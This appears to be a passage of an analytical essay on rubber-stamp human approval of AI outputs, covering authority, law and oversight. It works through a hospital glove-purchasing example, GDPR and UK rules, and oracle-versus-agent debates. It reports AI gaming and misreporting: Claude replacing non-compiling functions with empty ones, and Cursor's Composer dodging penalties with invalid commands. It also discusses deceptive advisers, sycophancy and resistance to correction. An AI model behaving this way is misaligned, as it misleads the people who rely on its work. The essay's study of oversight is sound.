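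A boss can also deliberately let decisions through. Aghion and Tirole describe a superior who builds a reputation for intervening only on important matters, and they explicitly distinguish this from rubber-stamping. She knows enough to overrule her staff and chooses not to. An officer who looks into the paper-towel contract, finds that she doesn't care who wins, and leaves the choice to the AI still has real authority over that contract.

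### Overload and initiative

Aghion and Tirole also find an advantage in having a boss who is too busy. A subordinate who expects her to overrule him has little reason to look for good ideas. If she has too many people to supervise, his proposals are more likely to go through, so he works harder on them. In their model, the best-run firm always gives a manager somewhat more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise. Promising not to interfere wouldn't have the same effect, because nobody would believe her.

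The extra effort can outweigh her loss of control. Suppose a human buyer works for the officer and learns the market only 30% of the time while she supervises him closely. With α at 0.9, her expected benefit is 0.71. If she becomes too busy to interfere and he responds by learning the market 90% of the time, her expected benefit rises to 0.82. But if α is only 0.5, the same change lowers it from 0.66 to 0.48.

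This is the weakest part of the analogy with AI. The buyer might stop looking for better suppliers after she has overruled him a few times, but a drafting AI doesn't get discouraged. Its knowledge of the market depends on the model, the data it can access and how much computing the group pays for. When the officer stops reviewing carefully, the group loses her knowledge and probably gets no extra effort from the AI.

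The subordinate in the model also has interests of his own, such as perks or a better career, and may keep information from a boss who would use it to overrule him. A well-designed drafting AI has no such interests, but its α can still be low if its developers left something out of its objective, such as whether the gloves split. The group can replace a buyer whose judgment it dislikes, and his mistakes affect only the contracts he handles. If one AI proposes every supplier, a flaw in its objective may affect every contract.

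More checking doesn't always discourage a subordinate. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases such as embezzlement, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong and closer inspection makes people behave better. Inspecting an AI's orders more closely won't improve the AI unless somebody uses the results to change it.

The principal in the model accepts proposals because she knows how little she knows. An officer who has drifted into approving everything may still believe she is choosing. The model shows who gains control but doesn't explain why she drifted.

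Real authority is hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest asking staff, looking at whom the decisions benefit, and counting how often the boss overrules people. That count needs correcting, because subordinates don't propose what they expect her to reject. They also suggest finding out whom people in the organisation court. If the glove firms stop taking the purchasing officer to lunch and start rewriting their catalogue entries to suit the AI, the AI is probably choosing the gloves.

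### When "how" settles "what"

Someone might accept all this but reply that the AI controls only details, since people decide what they want and the AI works out how to get it. There is some evidence for this division of labour in programming.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done, while execution decisions covered which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions, from which Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how.

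Even on these figures, Claude made about 30% of the decisions on what to do. The percentages give every decision equal weight, so choosing a file name could count as much as choosing where to store customers' data. They also depend on a model identifying decisions correctly.

Some choices about how to do a job also determine what the person who assigned it gets. If four firms can supply the same gloves at nearly the same price, the ward won't care which one the AI chooses. But if one firm's gloves tear so often that nurses wear two pairs at a time, sixty boxes from that firm will last only as long as thirty from another. One test is whether the person would value the results of all the permitted methods about equally. If she wouldn't, whoever chooses the method also decides part of what she gets.

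In the Bun rewrite, for example, the limit of 64 meant that the new program could handle far fewer long filenames than the old one. Nobody had asked for that change, but setting the limit looks like pure execution because it is just a number in a line of code.

Small choices can also add up. Hundreds of separate orders, each too minor to bring to the officer, can leave the group dependent on one glove supplier.

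Users can hand over more work without handing over more of these choices. In Anthropic's data, each instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions by Claude, compared with about five for a novice. The users who knew most left the most work to the agent, but this only appears to contradict Aghion and Tirole, because those users could still make the important choices themselves. In one of Anthropic's examples, an accountant with no experience of Python spells out for Claude how a script has to reconcile the accounts. Claude can write every line of that script without deciding anything the accountant cares about. A novice who just asks for "a bookkeeping tool" leaves the rules to Claude as well, even if the job takes fewer steps.

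### What the law counts as a human decision

Lawmakers and regulators have had to decide whether a decision counts as human because a person signed it. The judge in the Cigna case relied on the terms of an insurance plan, but Europe has general rules. Most of these rules concern decisions about people, so they wouldn't cover glove orders, but they would matter if the hospital group used an AI to score applicants for nursing jobs and a manager approved the rejections.

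The best-known rule is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. As worded when the EU's Court of Justice interpreted it in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), it gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision produces legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The word "solely" looks like a loophole, because an employer could pay someone to confirm automated rejections without reviewing them.

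Regulators don't accept automatic approval as human review. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, summarised its own guidance and that of the European Data Protection Board, a body of EU regulators. Under that guidance, reviewers must check the system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it. Their part must be active and "not just a token gesture". They must weigh up and interpret the recommendation, and they need the "authority and competence" to go against it.

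Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), a legal commentary, explains why record-keeping matters. If reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated.

#### The SCHUFA judgment

*OQ v Land Hessen*, case C-634/21, is usually called the SCHUFA case, after a German credit agency. A lender refused a woman, identified as OQ in the judgment, a loan after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual loan decisions.

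The Court of Justice of the European Union applied three conditions. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The judges held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a credit score. SCHUFA's scoring was plainly automated. On the third condition, the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The EU court therefore ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

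The judges reasoned that the law could be circumvented if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA then wouldn't have to explain its scoring, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the score worked.

The judges considered the banks' reliance on the score when they asked whether the score significantly affected people. They didn't rule that a loan officer who always agrees with a score makes the bank's own decision "solely" automated. Their argument about circumvention concerned three parties, so it may not apply to a hospital group that scores its own applicants.

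Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the ruling rests on the factual finding about how often low scores led to refusals. That is a kind of approval rate, and it can be the same for a bank that studied every application and agreed with the score as for one that read nothing. The careful bank's own decision would pass the regulators' test for human involvement, but the score it bought could still count as an automated decision.

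#### Meaningful involvement in Britain

Britain has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision is reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

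Organisations may now take most significant decisions about people automatically, provided that they tell the people concerned and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain where a decision uses sensitive data, such as health records. At many employers, a token approval therefore now hides a failure to provide these safeguards rather than a forbidden decision.

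The same Act sets a much looser test for Britain's intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process has no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who approves everything without reading it has had that opportunity, so her decisions would not count as entirely automated.

In draft guidance from March 2026, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the regulator lists what the person involved should do. She should:

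- assess the decision at a point where she can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The list isn't exhaustive, and the ICO wants people to apply it to every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. If the officer's 400 weekly orders were decisions about people and she read only 40 of them, the other 360 would be solely automated. Designing the system doesn't count as human involvement either, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person.

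The ICO applied the test to recruitment in *Meaningful human involvement*. The evidence suggested that software was making decisions that most of the employers it talked to thought the software only supported. They thought this because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected the candidates. In one case study, the software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all of them but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as rubber-stamped and solely automated, even though a person clicked on each one.

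A manager using the same software throughout can therefore make human decisions about the candidates who look strong and automated decisions about the rest. The ICO lets employers either ensure real human involvement for every candidate or apply the safeguards for automated decisions.

These tests concern what reviewers do and are able to do, not how many errors they catch. A trained manager with full authority could read every file and still reject good nurses as often as bad ones.

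#### Automation bias in the AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Among other things, providers must supply the system in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the article calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse it, and to stop the system. Each of these duties applies only "as appropriate and proportionate".

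Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

A manager can know about automation bias and still approve 300 applications unread because it is nearly six o'clock. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Her employer, not the software provider, decides how many applications she has to get through. It is also hard to see how an inspector would prove that someone wasn't enabled to "remain aware" of the bias.

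Article 14 doesn't apply yet because EU lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026 by adopting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover.

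### Who answers for a decision nobody made

Some critics think laws like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee the software governments use. Some restrict "solely" automated decisions, some stress that officials can overrule the software, and some require "meaningful" human input. His first objection is that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. They defer to bad advice and override good advice, and warning them about this or explaining the system's output doesn't reliably help.

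Green also objects that the policies do harm even when nobody intends it. A government can introduce a faulty system and defend it by pointing to the official who has the final say. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on that official rather than the agency that bought the system or the company that built it. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green would make them justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

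In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator who takes the blame to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. Unlike the car part, which protects the driver, a *moral crumple zone* protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the expense of the person nearest the controls.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the control panel misled the operators into thinking that a stuck valve had closed. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the crew had to take over an aircraft that normally flew itself at that height. The operators made mistakes in both accidents, but she argues that public accounts gave too much weight to those mistakes and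 too little to the systems that had made them likely.

The purchasing officer is in a similar position. If a patient has a severe reaction to latex gloves, the log will record that she approved the order, but not that she had 399 others that week. In the model with E at 0.05, she makes only one in twenty of the choices recorded under her name.

That is a good argument against blaming her for everything, but not against having a named approver. Without one, a patient who asks why the ward had latex gloves may only be told that "the system ordered them". A named person can be questioned. An officer who expects to answer for bad orders is also more likely to tell her manager, in writing, that she can't review 400 a week.

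Responsibility can also make an officer check more. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal puts more effort into finding things out when she has more at stake. An officer who had drifted into clicking "approve" might start reading again if she knew that someone would ask her about the mistakes. But if she has 100 hours of reviewing to do in a 30-hour week, the threat of blame can't make her review it all. She may only learn to send back anything unusual, including good orders.

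So the value of naming her depends on whether she controls enough to do the job. Her manager partly controls whether she meets Crootof and colleagues' conditions for holding a person responsible (power, information, judgment and time). The manager decides how many orders she gets, and the group decided to buy the AI. If she lacks the time, it makes more sense to hold the manager and the group responsible for the errors she couldn't have caught, and to hold her responsible only for the ones she could have caught.

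Legal thinking has precedents for looking beyond who signed the form. Aghion and Tirole describe a common view among lawyers that a principal with direct power to intervene should be liable for harm an agent does but can't pay for. An AI meets that condition because it can't pay for anything. Aghion and Tirole also report growing support for considering real authority, which would make directors, parent companies or creditors more liable if they had fewer activities to oversee.

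That principle would reduce the officer's liability as her queue grew. If it also reduced the hospital group's liability, the group could protect itself by overloading her, so a court would have to ask who had created the overload. If the group were strictly liable, however, it might hand its purchasing to an outside firm to escape that liability. Aghion and Tirole cite evidence that some American companies split off risky activities after new environmental rules made them liable for the damage.

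## Whether unchecked deliverables amount to a delegated goal

Even if a court found that the purchasing officer no longer decides anything, the hospital group could reply that it never gave the AI a goal. It asked for drafts of purchase orders, and the AI still produces nothing else. An argument in four steps leads to the opposite conclusion:

1. When an AI has an output-directed task, the workflow is safe because a person stands between each output and its effect.
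2. An approval that ignores an output's merits is no such barrier.
3. Outputs that get this kind of approval therefore take effect as if the AI had executed them itself.
4. A stream of executed outputs that serves a standing purpose is, in effect, the pursuit of that purpose.

If all four are right, the workflow has the safety properties of goal delegation, although nobody decided to delegate a goal.

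Rules that keep a person between an AI and its effects on the world are attractive because they are easy to state. In the essay *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, Steve (no surname given) proposed forbidding very capable AI systems from doing anything except putting pixels on a screen. He thought outside auditors could check this more easily than a rule about how much freedom an agent may have. He has since added that the essay contains errors and doesn't reflect his current thinking. The purchasing office would pass such an audit because its AI only puts drafts in a queue. But one reader of the essay replied that people who remain only technically in the loop may make little difference in practice.

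The step from automatic approval to direct execution needs only small corrections. Orders still don't go out until the officer clicks, and the AI can still produce only purchase orders, so it can't telephone a supplier or write to the group's directors. The other steps need closer inspection.

### Safety without a reader

People don't usually check a pocket calculator's sums, yet calculators are safe to use, so a person's judgment can't be the only thing that makes an output safe. An AI that drafts orders is less reliable than a calculator, but its developers can build some safety into it too.

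*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes how developers might train a system that estimates probabilities so that the training never rewards an answer for what people do with it. The developers use a fixed collection of data, and nothing that happens after someone uses an answer affects the training. They are also barred from choosing between two versions of the system by comparing how each did after release. They can add later events to the data for the next version, but only as further facts to explain.

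The paper gives an example of the steering this is meant to prevent. A counter moves one step up or down at each turn. The predictor publishes a probability of a step up, and any published figure between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the true probability, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor with the goal of getting the counter to 10 could forecast 3/4 whenever the counter was below 10 and 1/4 whenever it was above.

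Up and down are interchangeable in this setup, so a predictor with no preference between outcomes must treat them as mirror images. Let b(z) be the amount by which its forecast exceeds 1/2 when the counter is at z. The condition is then

b(−z) = −b(z).

Steering the counter to 10 requires an upward push at both 5 and −5, so b would have to be positive at both, which breaks the condition. But the paper points out that a push towards zero from both sides satisfies the condition, so the predictor could still hold the counter at zero.

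Automatic approval can create the same kind of self-fulfilling forecast in the purchasing office. Suppose the AI drafts each order by predicting which supplier the group will use. That prediction can be wrong if the officer judges the suppliers herself, but if she approves every draft, it comes true whichever firm the AI names. Accuracy is then no longer a reason to choose one firm over another. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats this freedom as a danger and calls for each question to have exactly one right answer. The later paper leaves the choice among self-fulfilling answers to ordinary program code with explicit criteria that people can audit. Here, those criteria would determine which supplier gets the glove orders, so whoever wrote them would have set a goal.

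A disinterested predictor also guards against fewer problems than a good reviewer does. The paper's guarantee does not cover misuse by people, mistakes caused by missing data, or any agent that someone builds around the predictor. If the stock records leave out the basement, even a perfectly disinterested AI will draft an order for gloves that nobody needs. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* concludes that a predictor blind to every effect of its predictions would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody currently knows how to make training more likely to produce one.

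The claim about the person in between is therefore true only in a weaker form: the person supplies whatever safety the AI's design leaves out. If the AI's objective is badly chosen, the person may have to supply most of the safety.

### When every draft gets through

Drexler's neutral adviser is another kind of built-in safety. It ranks options by their value V alone, while a manipulative adviser multiplies V by the chance that the option will be accepted. When every option is certain to be accepted, that chance is always 1 and both advisers choose the same option.

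They also agree if the chance is 95% for every option, because multiplying every value by the same number doesn't change their order. An officer who sends back every twentieth draft unread therefore has the same effect as one who approves everything.

The thin gloves described earlier look good only because V measures nothing but money saved. Suppose they would save £150,000 a year but tear so often that their real value to the group is −£50,000, and that refusing them changes nothing. An officer accepts them 10% of the time if she reads an honest description, and 80% of the time if the AI lies about their thickness.

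For the manipulative adviser, the thin gloves with the lie score 0.8 × £150,000 = £120,000. That beats the £80,000 it could get by attaching a false deadline to the plan to split the business between two firms. The neutral adviser also recommends the thin gloves, and if it has a separate requirement to be accurate, it describes them honestly. On average, the real results are:

| | Officer reads the advice | Officer approves everything |
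|---|---|---|
| Manipulative adviser | −£40,000 | −£50,000 |
| Neutral adviser, with an accuracy requirement | −£5,000 | −£50,000 |

Neutrality saves the group £35,000 only while the officer reads the deliverables, because it ensures she has honest information but leaves her to correct the mistake in V.

If the officer approves everything, the manipulative adviser has nothing to gain by lying to her about the gloves, but she also loses the ability to catch a bad measure of value.

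Real officers are rarely this consistent. If an officer approves ordinary orders without review but stops at an order for 6,000 boxes, acceptance still depends on the draft. A manipulative adviser could then gain by splitting one large commitment into twelve ordinary-looking orders, while a neutral adviser could not. The adviser's neutrality is therefore worth having as long as the officer pays any attention.

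### Checks that remain

A group that no longer reads most of its orders can still audit some of them and switch the AI off. These powers limit how long a fault lasts, even if they don't help with an individual order.

The officer reads a random 40 of the 400 weekly orders and catches 60% of the bad ones among them. If a faulty price list raises the number of bad orders from 8 a week to 40, she will find two or three a week instead of one every two weeks. If she then stops the queue after two weeks, about 75 bad orders will have gone out. If nobody checks until the annual accounts, over 2,000 will have gone out. Her review makes the hospital group much safer even though she leaves most orders unread.

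So the claim that an empty approval is no barrier is true of each output but not of the whole workflow. How much this helps depends on the harm. A Friday audit comes too late for a patient who had a severe reaction to latex on Tuesday. The group can turn off the AI in a minute, but if its other glove suppliers have closed its accounts by then, replacing them may take months. An audit for bad orders will also miss harm caused by a pattern of orders that are each good on their own.

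### Does following advice make the adviser an agent?

Suppose a program only rates chess moves, and a person always plays the top-rated one without thinking. Together they play chess, perhaps very well.

A forum post announcing *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* started a dispute about such cases. One commenter argued that the paper distinguishes too sharply between agents and non-agents, because calling a chess model's outputs "moves" instead of "classifications" does not change the model. Another wrote that a system is an agent if people act on its advice in any way.

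The main reply was that training, not use, makes a system an agent. Powerful agents are worrying because training selects their outputs for causing certain outcomes, even if people try to prevent them. Such a system has to adjust its outputs to how people will respond. An oracle's answers depend on something like truth, so they stay the same whatever people plan to do with them. The commenter set aside self-fulfilling prophecies, which automatic approval can create.

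The reply suggests a test for the purchasing office. The group could tell the AI that someone will read every order closely from Monday, and then have someone do so. If the AI then drafts the same requests differently, it has been taking the reader into account.

Other commenters looked for a middle position. One suggested that a model and a way of using it might together form an agent, even if neither was one alone. Another thought people could easily build some kind of agent by accident once an oracle's outputs regularly had effects in the world, even without feedback. This commenter accepted that people could choose to create agents but was less sure they could easily avoid doing so. The defender of the training view agreed that a feedback loop could produce dangerous agency but thought asking an oracle for a plan was much less worrying.

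*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists gaps in the argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity's survival. One step in that argument is that such systems are likely to be goal-directed. *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) calls a system goal-directed if it ensures fairly reliably that some objective will be achieved. It applies this definition to the AI and its users together, which avoids the question of what the AI itself is. An oracle that suggests plans may not meet the definition, but the oracle and the people who carry out its plans can meet it together.

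By that standard, the hospital group and its AI are goal-directed, because the wards usually get their gloves. But so were the group and the clerk who used to draft the orders, so the definition can't show whether anyone has delegated a goal. That depends on whose purpose the combination serves. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, a group that can't judge the AI's proposals gets whatever ranks highest under the AI's objective.

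### A heater on a timer

Another objection is that an AI whose outputs are all executed may still not be pursuing a purpose if it can't respond to the results. A heater on a timer warms a room every morning, but it doesn't work harder when someone opens a window. A heater with a thermostat does, because the thermostat measures the temperature. An AI that drafts orders and never learns whether the gloves arrived is more like the heater on a timer.

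The objection is sound for an AI that is cut off from results, but results can also reach an AI indirectly. If a delivery fails, the ward runs short and files another request, and the AI drafts another order. The AI doesn't need to remember the first order, because the ward staff remember it. Similarly, the chess program receives the current board position, which reflects what happened after its last move.

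*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a user can turn a non-agentic system into an agent, even inadvertently, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal and then carrying out the answers. Feeding the system new observations could also make it aware of its own situation. A hospital group that added delivery reports to the AI's instructions, hoping for better drafts, would be feeding it such observations. This might be a sensible improvement, but probably nobody would record it as a change in the AI's role.

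### Which dangers carry over

According to the same paper, a dangerous agent needs three things: intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals that it pursues. Removing any one of them should prevent most of the risk of losing control. Automatic approval gives the AI more ways to act but doesn't by itself supply intelligence or goals, so it doesn't necessarily bring all the dangers of goal delegation.

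| Danger | Does automatic approval bring it at once? | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Following a wrong or incomplete purpose | Yes | Nothing |
| Errors that nobody filters out | Yes | Nothing |
| Small choices that add up | Yes, in a busy workflow | Many outputs with a common tendency |
| Adapting to obstacles | No | News of results, or a plan that provides for them |
| Seeking resources | No | A difficult goal, or training on distant results |
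| Resisting correction | No | A goal that extends beyond the current task |

The first two dangers require nothing more, because the reviewer was the remaining defence against them. If V leaves out torn gloves, torn gloves arrive. A standing instruction to choose the lowest price takes full effect from the first day, even if the AI forgets each order right after drafting it.

An AI whose objective covers only whether the current draft matches its request gains nothing from more money or influence next month, because neither can improve a draft it has already finished. It also has nothing to gain by resisting being switched off, since a shutdown wouldn't make that draft any worse. An AI with a goal such as lower spending over five years could benefit both from having more resources and from staying on.

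One participant in the forum dispute described a scale of training methods. A system at one end takes many actions per second over several years and learns from a company's share price. A system at the other end is scored directly on its outputs, not on what they cause. Today's reinforcement learning for language models, which rewards them for outcomes on shorter tasks, is in between. The participant argued that competent systems at the share-price end would almost certainly be powerful agents, while those at the other end were much less likely to be.

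A drafting AI may be less safe than its task suggests. Developers usually build such products on general-purpose models trained on many tasks, some of which reward results. A model that learned to work around obstacles in other tasks may do the same when drafting for a purchasing office, and an officer who doesn't read the drafts won't notice.

The difficulty of the goal also matters. Jenner and Treutlein accept that an AI could reliably drive a car from one place to another without being dangerous. But a system that reliably achieves something humanity currently can't must find new ways to do it, and they expect most of those ways to include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. Buying gloves is closer in difficulty to driving a car than to achieving something humanity can't.

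An organisation can also become unable to correct an AI even if the AI doesn't resist. After two years, the officer may no longer know the wards, and the group may have spent her old salary budget on something else. Switching the AI off would then leave nobody to draft 400 orders on Monday morning, so the directors might keep a system they knew to be faulty.

### Translations, code and plans

Suppose a company automatically publishes machine translations of its product pages. If 1% of 10,000 pages contain a serious error, 100 faulty pages go online, and a wrong dose on one of them could hurt someone. Nobody is there to catch the errors, but the company hasn't delegated a goal, because the system only has to convey what the text means, which requires no plans about customers. That would change if the company tried several versions of each page and kept the one that sold best. A version that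 promised more than the original might sell best, and the company would then be pursuing sales through claims that nobody at the company had read.

Merging code unread comes closer to delegating a goal. The code keeps running after the merge, and later changes build on it. A coding agent that starts each session with no memory can still read what earlier sessions left in the program and use test results to check whether its last attempt worked. It can therefore adapt to obstacles, though not always as its user would like. During the Bun rewrite, when functions wouldn't compile, Claude replaced them with empty ones.

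Code can also have abilities that its author lacks. In the forum dispute, one commenter imagined people asking an oracle what code to put into a robot and then using whatever it gave them. Even if the oracle only answered questions, the robot's program could monitor its surroundings and correct its own course. If nobody reads the code, a single approval can deploy an agent.

A plan can work similarly, with people in place of a robot. Suppose the directors ask for a plan to halve the cost of supplies within three years and carry out all sixty steps without assessing where they lead. One step might read, "If the supplier refuses the discount, move the surgical packs to its competitor." The plan can adapt to this obstacle even if the AI never runs again, because it already includes a response to a refusal and relies on the staff to notice one.

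*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes that asking even a non-agentic AI for action plans could bring back the dangers of goal-seeking. Picking the plans most likely to succeed may resemble maximising a reward, and if the goal is hard, the plan may exploit loopholes in the safety rules. That makes the forum's more relaxed view of plans doubtful for ambitious goals. For modest goals, the staff provide some protection. A buyer who has to cancel a contract reads at least that step, and may object if it looks illegal or cruel. She is much less likely to notice that steps 12, 31 and 47 together leave the group with no alternative supplier.

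### A year of correct orders

Suppose 40 of the 400 weekly orders, or 2,080 a year, are for gloves, and four firms sell similar gloves at nearly the same price. The AI's rule is to choose the cheapest firm that can deliver on time. In January, each firm is cheapest for about a quarter of the orders, depending on the size and the week.

Firm A offers a rebate that grows with order volume, and the purchasing software subtracts it from the listed price. After a few weeks of strong sales, the rebate makes firm A the cheapest supplier for more glove sizes, which brings it more orders and a larger rebate. By June it has half the glove business. In September two of the other firms stop quoting for the small orders they have left. By December nearly every order goes to firm A, so a fire at its warehouse would leave the wards without gloves.

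An auditor could examine all 2,080 orders and find nothing wrong, because each matched its request and went to the cheapest firm that could deliver on time. Each order also changed firm A's share of the year's orders by only about 0.05 percentage points, so no sensible limit on single orders would have stopped it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* recognises the general problem. It sets separate limits on the risk added by each answer and the risk from the whole run of answers, and concedes that meeting the first doesn't guarantee meeting the second. It suggests that developers could divide a total risk budget among the answers. For the hospital group, that would mean setting an annual limit on dependence and counting every order against it.

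The paper also argues that serious harm is unlikely to arise by chance, because it would require many coordinated errors. In its illustration, a chatbot has to get past a safety check 100 times with each of 100 users. If each wrong verdict had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The paper's argument doesn't rely on independence. But the glove orders show that such odds can be of little use, because none of the orders is an error and one rule coordinates them all.

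Automatic approval isn't the whole cause either, because an officer who carefully compared each order with its request would have approved the same 2,080. But when its officer stopped reading, the group lost the chance that she would see firm A's name forty times in a week and ask why.

The AI was not trying to make the group dependent either. The paper proposes that one sign of intention, which can be seen without looking inside a system, is that the system reliably produces an outcome that behaviour not aimed at it would almost never reach. If firm A raised its prices in October, the AI would start ordering from the remaining competitor the next morning and make no effort to bring firm A back. The AI is aiming for the lowest listed price, and the dependence is a side effect.

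The group has therefore delegated a goal in practice, but not the one it cares about. It wanted reliable supplies at low cost, and it now buys from whichever supplier lists the lowest price. An agent told the group's full goal and given access to the delivery records might have kept a second supplier as a backup. In this respect, the unacknowledged delegation is worse than an open one, which would at least have required someone to write the goal down.

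### The same process across a society

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a similar process on a much larger scale. AI makes people better at achieving what they can measure, and the measures gradually replace the goals they were meant to track. Reported crime may fall while actual crime does not, and people's wealth may grow on paper while they lose effective control over resources. Christiano also describes a more sudden danger from AI systems that seek influence, but the slower process can happen without such systems.

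*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, explains why societies might not correct the drift. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI does more of the work and makes more of the decisions, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. People can lose power this way through a series of replacements that can each look reasonable, without anyone handing it over on a particular day or an AI seizing it.

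People already depend on companies and states that they can't follow in detail, and most live better than their ancestors did. But those institutions have needed people as workers, customers and taxpayers, who could strike, shop elsewhere or vote. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken institutions' dependence on people. Their argument is a theory about where incentives lead and doesn't show how far or how fast the change will go. The hospital group's ward staff will complain when the gloves run out, and the group can look for another supplier, but a whole society has no comparable outside source of help.

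## What happens when AI is trained on approvals

The purchasing officer's approvals determine which orders go out, and they can also change the AI. If its developer uses them to train the next version, a bad order that she approves costs the hospital group money and also counts as an example of good work.

Training on approvals usually uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a system produces outputs and each output receives a numerical reward. Training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, so what the system learns depends on where the reward comes from.

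### Merit, acceptance and results

An expert could grade each order after checking it against the request and the stock records. The purchasing software could record whether the officer approved the order. Or the developer could wait a few months to see whether the ward had enough gloves and what they cost.

When an expert grades the order itself, the AI tends to learn an output-directed objective, though it learns only the merits that the expert can see.

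Rewarding an AI for later results tends to give it an objective about outcomes in the world. Training then reinforces whatever kept the wards supplied cheaply, whether that was a better choice of supplier or a false deadline that got the officer to sign.

If the officer reads the drafts, her acceptance roughly measures their merit. But the AI is rewarded for her click, whatever causes it. An adviser optimised for results benefits from having a good plan as well as from getting it accepted, whereas an AI trained only on acceptance benefits from a plan's quality only if the officer notices it.

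The coding tool Cursor has used acceptance as a reward. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which she can accept by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

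0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so it is worth showing only if p is above 25%. Using a more complicated version of this reward, Cursor trained a model that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Acceptance is probably a fair measure of merit here, because the suggestions are short and the programmer often knows what she was about to type.

Cursor later trained Composer, an agent that carries out longer coding tasks, on users' responses. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two ways it learned to avoid bad scores. The developers had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed both problems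 and corrected the reward.

### Two drafts for sixty boxes

Approving every order teaches the AI nothing about which orders are good. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general result that explains why. Let r be the reward for an output and β the strength of the training. In a standard idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each output by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The average level of any trait g, such as a confident tone, therefore changes by

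Cov(g, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)],

where the covariance and the average are over the old system's outputs. If every output earns the same reward, the covariance is zero and nothing changes. Sending back every twentieth order unread also teaches nothing, apart from random noise, because no trait makes approval more likely.

Training AI on approvals is dangerous when they vary with surface features such as length, fluency or confidence. An officer who approves bad orders as often as good ones may still approve orders more often when they come with long explanations. Training on her decisions would then produce longer explanations.

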